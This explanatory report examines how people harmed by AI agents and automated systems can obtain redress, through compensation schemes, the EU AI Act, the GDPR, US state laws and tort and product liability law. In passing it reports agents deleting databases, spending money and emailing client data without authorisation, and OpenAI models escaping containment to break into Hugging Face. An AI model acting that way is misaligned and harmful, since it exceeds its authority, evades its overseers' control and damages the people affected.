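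People in the first two schemes can take a fixed £75,000 or ask for an assessment. More than 9,300 claimants in the main scheme had received fixed awards. In the High Court group, 158 people took the fixed sum. The rest, including 35 with unsettled claims, had received about £670,000 each on average. The difference shows how far a fixed sum can fall short for the worst affected. It does not show that everyone who took £75,000 would have received far more from an assessment, because people with large losses had more reason to choose one.

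By December 2025, 1,169 claimants had switched from assessment to the fixed sum of £75,000, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 19 December 2025*. Some probably accepted less to finish sooner, but others may have switched because £75,000 was more than they had lost.

### Flat payments and individual assessments compared

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a faulty program harms 1,000 people. It costs 600 of them €10,000 each, 300 of them €30,000 each and 100 of them €150,000 each, for a total loss of €30 million.

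The compensation office can make 500 flat payments a month at a cost of €200 each. It can finish 25 individual assessments a month at a cost of €5,000 each. Claimants who choose assessment can prove only 80% of their loss, because some of the evidence is missing. In the combined scheme, everyone gets the flat sum first, and the 100 people with the largest losses then ask for an assessment.

| | Flat €30,000 | Assessment for all | Flat sum, then assessment on request |
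|---|---|---|---|
| Last person paid | Month 2 | Month 40 | Month 6 |
| Administrative cost | €0.2 million | €5 million | €0.7 million |
| Compensation paid | €30 million | €24 million | €39 million |
| Overpayment | €12 million | None | €12 million |
| Underpayment | €12 million | €6 million | €3 million |

The flat scheme pays out exactly the total loss, but it gives 600 people three times what they lost and 100 people only a fifth of what they lost. Assessing everyone avoids overpayment but underpays everyone, and someone who lost €10,000 may wait more than three years for €8,000. The combined scheme leaves the least underpayment and costs the most.

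Its speed depends on how many people ask for an assessment. In the Netherlands, the number of claims for further losses equalled about 43% of the number of recognised victims. If 430 people in the example asked for an assessment, the assessments would take about 17 months instead of four and cost €2.15 million instead of €0.5 million.

Administrative costs also vary. Running the second Robodebt settlement was estimated to cost A$56.9 million, or about A$455 for each registered claimant, which is about a quarter of a fixed payment of A$1,750. For Horizon, legal costs alone had reached £126.1 million by June 2026, or 8% of the compensation paid, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026).

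Overpayment is hard to measure. When Dutch members of parliament asked how often compensation exceeded the real damage, the government gave the average payment but no figure for overpayment. It was unlikely to have one, because flat payments save time by not measuring each loss.

Dutch parents who turn down a flat offer for their further losses and ask for an individual calculation cannot go back to the flat amount, according to a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house. For the flat amount, the government mostly presumes that the false demand caused the loss, but parents who ask for an individual calculation must show that it probably did, according to the Staten-Generaal version of the same letter. A parent with large losses but few documents must therefore either accept a flat amount that may be too low or risk getting even less. Treating the flat amount as a minimum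 would remove that risk, though more people would then ask for an individual calculation.

### Why the schemes kept growing

Delays in admitting the errors made the harm worse in all four cases. Robodebt kept issuing debts for years after the first legal warning, and the Post Office defended Horizon for about two decades. Meanwhile, people borrowed money, lost businesses or went to prison, so the eventual bill covered far more than the sums originally taken.

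The wrongdoer also held most of the records. In the Robodebt case, the first settlement looked much fairer than it was because the government had not produced some documents. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), it had not produced them because they were not relevant to the claim as the claimants' lawyers had framed it. But the lawyers could not easily frame a claim around evidence they had never seen. Dutch parents' files can run to more than a thousand pages. The compensation office took an average of 91 days to redact and supply a file in 2025, and had cut this to 45 days by March 2026.

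The most serious losses were often indirect, and the schemes were slow to recognise them. Some people took their own lives after receiving a Robodebt notice. Only the second settlement covers close relatives and partners who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. In the Netherlands, authorities took children from some affected families. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government had promised to review all these removals but was not doing so for the time being.

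On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, as Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports. Other children may now bring similar claims.

Several schemes had to reopen or expand because the first version left out people or losses. The main Horizon scheme closed in 2020 and reopened in October 2022. The Post Office has since paid about £120 million in top-ups to people who had settled for less than £75,000. In October 2025, the government opened another scheme for users of Capture, an older Post Office program. It had paid them more than £8.5 million by July 2026, according to *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Even when a quick settlement ends a lawsuit, the dispute is likely to continue if important facts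 come out later.

### What a private AI company could copy

An AI company could adopt much of this without a new law. If its agent wrongly charged thousands of people, the company could stop collecting at once, refund the charges and make a flat interim payment while it assessed larger losses. It could presume that its agent caused a typical loss when its logs show that the agent acted on the person's account. It could publish updated claims figures every month, as the British government does. If new evidence appeared, it could top up earlier settlements without waiting for a court to set them aside.

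It should also pay people automatically where it can. The first Robodebt settlement did not require people to register, but the second did, and only about 34% of those eligible had registered by the deadline in March 2026. Beach thought that many of the others might struggle with any official process. A company can avoid this problem with customers whose payment details it holds, but not with strangers it has not identified. The governments at least had the name of everyone they had sent a demand.

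Beach appointed the victims' law firm to run the Robodebt compensation scheme, partly because he feared that an accounting firm might rely too heavily on "algorithmic procedures". People harmed by an automated decision may reasonably want a person to decide their claims, though an AI company might be tempted to have a model do it.

Other parts of these schemes needed the powers of a state. Britain quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions through an act of parliament. The Netherlands cancelled debts that victims owed to public bodies. Australia is changing its laws so that Robodebt payments do not count as taxable income or reduce people's benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. An AI company can ask a court, tax office or credit agency to reverse the effects of its agent's mistake, but it can't make them agree. The Robodebt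 victims also obtained documents through an inquiry that had the power to seize them, and a company would not usually set up such an inquiry into itself.

The largest difference between these schemes and one run by an AI company is funding. The Dutch government expects to spend up to €11.6 billion and can draw on taxes. The Post Office is a company, but it relies on its owner, the British government, to fund the Horizon payments. A start-up with the same liabilities and no such owner would probably go bankrupt unless it had insurance or could draw on a standing compensation fund. Even a wealthy AI company's shareholders may resist a flat payment that gives many claimants more than they lost.

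## What do AI laws and standards require after harm?

The compensation schemes for Robodebt, the Dutch parents, MiDAS and Horizon came years after the first losses. Newer AI laws create duties that start within days of an incident. They may require a company to report what happened, correct its system or explain a decision, but very few require it to pay compensation. Some also let people complain to an authority.

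### What the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who receives public benefits. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. Many ordinary agents fall into neither group. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would not normally be high-risk, nor would the brand-protection agent in the lamp seller's case.

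The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products. The change affects the Act's duties after harm in different ways:

- Article 20, on corrective action, is among the postponed rules.
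- Articles 73 and 86, on incident reports and explanations, have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the omnibus also postponed the rule that classifies a system as high-risk.
- Articles 55 and 85, on the most capable models and on complaints, kept their original dates and apply now.

The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to national officials about the proposal, explained that the Article 86 duty, even if it formally exists, has no practical effect while no company is subject to it.

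Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after 2027. If a company put the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A job applicant rejected in 2029 by an unchanged hiring system from 2026 might therefore have no right to an explanation under the Act.

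### Correcting the system and reporting the incident

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers and importers (Springlex, *Article 20 Corrective actions and duty of information*). If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities, but Article 20 does not require it to tell the injured person. These duties depend on a breach of the Act rather than on harm, so they might not apply when a compliant system injures someone.

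Harm triggers Article 73, which deals with serious incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

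The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the amended text, also sets outer limits, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

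Suppose an AI agent sorts emergency calls, and the ambulance service learns on 1 March 2028 that the agent's mistake may have caused a caller's death. The agent's developer must report this by 11 March, and can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the agent in a way that could hide the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Article 73 does not require anyone to inform the caller's family.

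Under the draft guidance, a deployer that cannot reach the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. This would cover providers that are slow to answer or have gone out of business. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that, to avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules, as critical infrastructure does.

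### Duties already in force for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models on the market. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They must report "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) and include possible corrective measures. The duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission published a form for these reports that November (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025).

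A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines. Companies that follow it send a first report within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

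The Hugging Face intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July 2026, so a report under the code would have been due by 25 July. It is uncertain whether Article 55 covers the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never put it on the market. Even if it does, the report would have gone to the AI Office, not to Hugging Face.

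The omnibus also introduced a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If such misuse is reasonably foreseeable, a provider needs adequate safeguards, which according to the regulation's preamble include correcting reported misuse. A victim's report could therefore lead to a correction, but the victim would have to rely on other laws to have the image deleted or to get compensation.

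### Complaints and explanations

Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. But Article 85 sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't give the authority power to award the complainant anything.

The AI Office has its own complaint form for AI systems built on a model from the same company, with some exceptions, and for AI built into very large online platforms. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to identify themselves. They receive a reference number, and the office tells them if their complaint falls outside its remit. The form excludes breaches of Article 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*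 accepts those, but only from companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. If a stranger's model entered a shop's computers and the developer failed to report the incident, the shop could not use either channel to complain about that failure.

Under the omnibus, a company facing an AI Office decision can see the office's file on it, apart from confidential and internal documents, but the regulation gives complainants no matching right. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that a small firm that complains about its model supplier does so under its own name, in a file the supplier may read and the Commission keeps for ten years. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the office must answer within four months, but it has no such deadline for answering individuals.

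Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them if the deployer relied on a high-risk system from Annex III and they think the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. The deployer must describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

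People harmed by an AI decision may need an explanation of it to get a remedy. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, describes an explanation as "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations should be detailed enough for people to challenge a decision. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act will have limited practical effect because EU privacy law already contains a similar right.

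### Review and compensation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018, gives injured people more than the AI Act does, even though it was not written with AI agents in mind.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that use a person's data and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law allows them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can have a human step in, give their own view and contest the result. For example, if a bank's agent refuses a loan without human involvement, the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider, and the bank normally has a month to respond.

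Companies can't always avoid Article 22 by adding a human signature. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. An agent's recommendation might count too if staff nearly always follow it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court ruled that a person is entitled to an understandable account of how the company actually used their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. If the company claims the details are secret, a court or regulator decides what to disclose.

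Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers financial or other damage because a company broke the regulation can claim compensation from the controller, the company that decided how to use the data. Firms that process data for the controller are liable if they broke their own duties or its instructions. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for what caused the damage. If several companies shared responsibility for the same unlawful processing, the claimant can recover the whole sum from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. A person harmed by an AI agent might therefore not have to work out each firm's share of the fault in the supply chain.

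The claimant still has to prove a breach, damage and a link between them. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone is not enough, though the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Companies can't claim under Article 82 for their own losses, so a business that lost its order history couldn't use it. The article also doesn't cover harm unrelated to personal data.

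The GDPR also requires warnings when personal data is lost, leaked or destroyed. The controller usually has 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell the regulator. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay. The furniture shop whose agent emailed the client list to a competitor might therefore have to warn its clients. But if an AI model breaks into another organisation's database, the organisation that held the data normally has to warn people, and it may not know of the intrusion until the model's developer tells it.

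### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of the largest AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

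The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model or its underlying files that causes death or injury. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known deaths or injuries, so it might qualify only under the deception criterion. The deletion at PocketOS would almost certainly not qualify.

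New York's RAISE Act imposes no duties until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act closer to California's law. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California gives them 15 days. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that a critical incident has occurred, so a company that takes weeks to reach that conclusion could still report on time.

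According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, an incident report under New York's RAISE Act must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The list does not include who was harmed or what they lost. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, as they can in California, but the RAISE Act does not give affected people a right to sue.

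### What remains of Colorado's right to appeal

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024, but repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The law would have let people appeal harmful automated decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans, with human review where technically feasible. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to that case and to President Trump's opposition to state regulation of AI.

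The replacement, SB 26-189, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about a person. After a bad result, that person can ask how to obtain and correct the personal data behind the decision. They can also request meaningful human review, but Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the company must provide it only where "commercially reasonable". That wording may let companies refuse because review would cost too much.

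Even so, the right could be useful. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law covers insurance and public benefits, which California's privacy rules on automated decisions do not. A Coloradan who lost benefits because a system misread their income, as Robodebt did, could have the figure corrected and ask a person to review the decision. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, so if an agency ignored the request, the claimant could not sue under the law to make it comply.

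### A treaty and three voluntary standards

The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds only countries that ratify it, and needed five ratifications, including three from Council members, to enter into force. Article 14 requires countries bound by the convention to make effective remedies available when AI systems lead to human rights violations. They must ensure that relevant information about these systems is documented and, where appropriate, shared with the people affected, in enough detail for them to contest a decision. Those people must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects.

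These articles are unusual because they deal with what the injured person needs to know. But they bind governments rather than companies, and they require remedies only as far as a country's existing international obligations do. They also concern violations of human rights, so a shop that lost sales to a stranger's agent might gain nothing from them.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published its due diligence guidance for responsible AI in 2026. It uses the six steps that the OECD already recommends for managing harm in business, from adopting a policy to providing a remedy. Under the guidance, as under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should help repair harm that it caused or contributed to, but compliance is voluntary. About 50 governments run offices called National Contact Points, which hear complaints that a multinational has ignored the OECD's standards for business.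 These offices can mediate and publish their conclusions but cannot order anyone to pay.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. Its "Manage" function covers what an organisation does about the risks it has found. It recommends that organisations have a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, plans for incident response and recovery, and a process for appeals. It also recommends that they tell affected communities about incidents and errors. A deployer could use these points as a checklist, but the framework does not specify how quickly to act or what to offer people who were harmed.

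ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Auditors can certify that a company meets it, and a customer can demand certification in a contract. When something fails to meet the organisation's requirements, the organisation has to correct it, deal with the consequences and consider whether the cause could produce the same problem elsewhere. The standard's list of controls also includes a way for outsiders to report adverse effects and a plan for telling users about incidents. But certification does not guarantee that the company will compensate anyone.

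### Who is told, and what the injured person receives

The table shows when each duty has practical effect.

| Duty and start date | Who must act | How fast | Who is told | What the affected person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 (December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system | Immediately | Distributors, deployers and sometimes authorities | Nothing directly |
| AI Act, Article 73 (December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days at most | National authority or AI Office | Nothing directly |
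| AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Nothing directly |
| AI Act, Article 85 (in force) | Authority that receives a complaint | No deadline | The authority, by the person complaining | A chance that the authority will act |
| AI Act, Article 86 (December 2027) | Deployer | No deadline | The person who asks | An explanation |
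| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Controller | Normally a month to respond | The person who asks | Human review of an automated decision |
| GDPR, data breaches (in force) | Controller | 72 hours for the regulator, without undue delay for people | Regulator, and people at high risk | A warning |
| GDPR, Article 82 (in force) | Controller or processor | No deadline | Nobody automatically | Compensation for proven damage |
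| SB 53 (in force) | Developer of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State emergency office, or an authority such as the police | Nothing directly |
| RAISE Act (January 2027) | Developer of the largest models | 72 hours | New York's financial regulator | Nothing directly |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Deployer | After a request | The person who asks | Data correction, and human review if commercially reasonable |
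| Council of Europe convention (after ratification) | National governments | No deadline | Authorities, and affected people where appropriate | Access to a remedy for human rights violations |
| OECD guidance (voluntary) | Companies | No deadline | Affected people | A remedy, if the company follows the guidance |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Organisations that adopt it | No deadline | Affected communities | Information and possibly an appeal |
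| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Organisations that adopt it | Set by the organisation | Users | A way to report harm |

The table largely supports the complaint that these duties serve regulators more than injured people. Every duty to report a serious AI incident is owed to a public authority, and none requires the company to tell the victim. The omnibus sends the fines that the AI Office imposes under its new powers to the EU's general budget. When the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) introduced the draft guidance on Article 73, it listed the aims of reporting as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, acting quickly and building public trust, but did not include helping victims recover their losses.

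The complaint is less fair to the laws on automated decisions. A person refused a loan or a benefit can get an explanation, a review or both, at least once the new rules start. These rights are designed for decisions like these and do much less for someone affected by an agent's action, such as the stranger whose flight it cancelled by mistake or the company whose files it deleted. They may need a refund or a backup more than an explanation.

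In December 2026, every right in the table that lets an individual demand something from a company comes from the GDPR. For now, an injured person in the EU is often better off asking whether the company misused their data than whether it broke the AI Act.

Lawmakers can reply that they intended other laws, not the AI Act, to provide for compensation. According to the Act's preamble, other EU and national laws already provide remedies, and the Act's complaint procedure does not affect them. The EU Product Liability Directive covers compensation for defective products. This division is reasonable if victims can find out what happened to them and prove it.

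### Whether incident reports help later claims

Incident reports might help with that problem. A developer that has to report within days must investigate its system's actions while the records still exist. Article 73 stops it from changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to keep documents. The code of practice for the most capable models similarly supports recording information before an incident, because it may otherwise be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". A victim who sues years later could benefit from these measures, even if the original report went only to a regulator.

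Official records helped the Robodebt victims because a royal commission had published them. Most AI incident reports will stay confidential. The Act's confidentiality rules cover information that companies send to the AI Office under the code, and the office may use what it collects in its investigations of AI systems only for the purposes of the Act. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law. From 2027, its emergency office will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, so a victim could not use it to find out which company's model had harmed them.

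There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A report may describe an unfixed security weakness or contain other people's personal data. Companies may also write more frankly if they don't expect the public to read it. The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to reassure them. None of these reasons prevents a regulator from telling a known victim that an incident affected them, or from giving them an edited copy of the report.

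Public information is less useful as evidence. The AI Office must publish its decision when it finds that a company covered by its new powers has broken the Act, or when it accepts binding promises from such a company. These decisions name the company and give the main findings, but they may come long after the harm, and many incidents will never lead to one. The OECD also runs a free public monitor of AI incidents. Its page on the Hugging Face case, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, contains an AI-written summary with links to news articles. People could not learn from the summary that the models had used their accounts on another service.

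Affected people can reach the evidence indirectly. If their work requires it, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request documents that companies have created under the AI Act. The authority that supervises the company must obtain these documents if necessary. A job applicant who suspects that a hiring agent discriminated against her could take her case to an equality body, which may be able to see records she can't. This route will matter more once the high-risk rules apply and companies have to keep such records.

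The other way, already available, is a request under Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, usually free of charge and within a month. This could include entries in an agent's log that concern them, though the company can withhold details that would harm other people's rights. The passenger whose flight an agent cancelled could use a request to find out when the agent acted and what information it used, provided she knows which company to ask.

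## When can an injured person win compensation in court?

The passenger may learn from the agent's log why she lost her flight, but she still needs a legal ground for making someone pay. If she has no contract with the company, that ground usually has to come from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The most likely grounds are negligence, product liability and the rules that make one party liable for another's actions. Courts have ruled on few harms by AI agents, so lawyers mostly argue from cases about chatbots, cars and much older accidents.

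### Negligence

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a person suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

The harm must also have been foreseeable, but courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. An injured person may therefore still win when nobody predicted what an AI agent would do. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The boy won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps within reach of children, even though nobody would have expected an explosion.

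On that reasoning, someone whose data an agent deletes does not have to show that anyone foresaw how the agent would come to run the delete command. After the publicity about Replit and PocketOS, a company would struggle to argue that it could not foresee data loss from an agent with unrestricted power to delete. Foreseeability is harder to prove when an agent does something new. California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion may test this issue.

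The standard of reasonable care also changes. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that seems careful today may look negligent once industry standards become more settled, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had been careful. This is easy if an agent deleted data and a missing confirmation step would have blocked the deletion, but much harder if the claimant argues that the developer should have trained the model differently. An agent may behave differently each time it attempts a task, so rerunning the task with a better model does not prove what would have happened in the original run.

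Another obstacle for many people harmed by a stranger's agent is that negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for income they lost when residents moved away. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The car rental businesses that lost a weekend's work when PocketOS's database disappeared could face the same objection, and so could the lamp seller whose listing was removed because of a mistaken notice.

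### Defective products in the United States

US product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer they never dealt with. The claim can be based on a manufacturing defect, a design defect or inadequate warnings. Software rarely has manufacturing defects because every copy is normally the same, so claims about an AI agent will mostly concern its design or warnings.

In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a safer design was reasonable and available. For an agent that deletes files, the safer design might be a 48-hour delay, like the one Railway later extended to all deletions. For an agent that gives harmful advice, the claimant may need experts to show that another way of training the model was feasible and would have prevented the harm. A court applying this test comes close to asking whether the developer was careless, even though lawyers call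 product liability "strict".

Another, older argument is that software is a service or a form of speech, so product liability law does not apply to it. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed to settle this with the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. But claimants would still face arguments about whether developers took enough care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which criticises the bill, quotes a provision that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care".

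### When one party answers for another

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. The agent's authorized acts bind the principal, and an employer generally has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work.

AI agents do not fit these rules well. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool rather than an agent because it is not a person. An employer is also normally liable only if an employee did something wrong, and courts have no standard for what a reasonable program would do. But the injured person may not need these rules, because a court can treat the tool's actions as those of whoever used it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct.

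It is hard to tell whether an injured person can win compensation when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's Operator agent spent a user's money without authorisation. The shop that took such an order could argue that the user had given the agent the power to buy and had to bear the consequences. The user would then have to try to recover the money from OpenAI.

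Agency law can also allow claims against a supplier. In the discrimination lawsuit against Workday, the court let claims proceed on the theory that the company, through its screening software, had acted as an agent of the employers. PYMNTS notes that a rejected applicant may therefore be able to sue the supplier directly. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

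### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes several of these obstacles for consumers. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. An agent on sale before that date can still come under the new rules if a later update or further learning changes it substantially.

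The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Liability is strict, so claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. They do not need to have bought the product.

An injured person can sue the company that made the agent and the supplier of a defective component, which could be the underlying model. If both are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full sum from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or authorised representative. A business that merely uses an agent is not liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the agent. If a business chooses an agent's permissions poorly and a stranger is harmed as a result,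 the stranger may therefore have to rely on national negligence law.

The directive compensates only certain kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes

The directive covers the financial losses that result from such damage, and national law determines whether a claimant also receives money for distress. Discrimination, a privacy breach or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself for a claim under the directive.

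A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court must consider the product's cybersecurity, any ability to keep learning after its release, and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. Developers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries can restrict this defence. Developers can't escape liability merely because the defect arose after the sale if it came from an update they controlled or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update.

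The rules on evidence matter most for AI agents. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

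A further presumption applies to very complex products. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving their case after the company has disclosed its evidence, they need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

### Two deletions

Suppose Marta, who lives in Lisbon, buys a file-management agent in January 2027 and asks it to remove duplicates. It deletes 14,000 family photographs and empties the backup. A recovery service charges her €900 and restores most of the photographs.

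Marta can show what she asked for and what disappeared, which should be enough to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to produce the agent's log. If the log shows that the agent treated photos taken on the same day as duplicates, she has strong evidence of a defect. If the developer produces nothing, the court presumes a defect. She should recover the €900, and Portuguese law would decide whether she gets anything for the permanently lost photographs.

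Marta's claim has limits. If she had a free copy on another device, she may have no financial loss to claim. If she clicked through a clear warning, the court may reduce her compensation. The directive's preamble also excludes data used even partly for work. If Marta is a photographer who puts some of the family pictures in her professional portfolio, she may not be able to claim for those pictures.

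Few people would go to court alone for €900. EU law lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people with similar claims, which would make more sense if the same update had deleted thousands of albums.

Suppose the same agent deletes the appointment database of a physiotherapy company with five staff. The company spends €8,000 rebuilding its records and loses €22,000 from missed appointments.

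| Question under the directive | Marta | The physiotherapy company |
|---|---|---|
| Can this claimant sue? | Yes, she is an individual | No, only individuals can claim |
| Does the lost data count? | Yes, if she did not use it for work | No, it was professional data |
| What is the loss? | €900 for recovery | €30,000, none of it recoverable under the directive |
| Can the developer's contract limit the claim? | No | The directive offers no protection |

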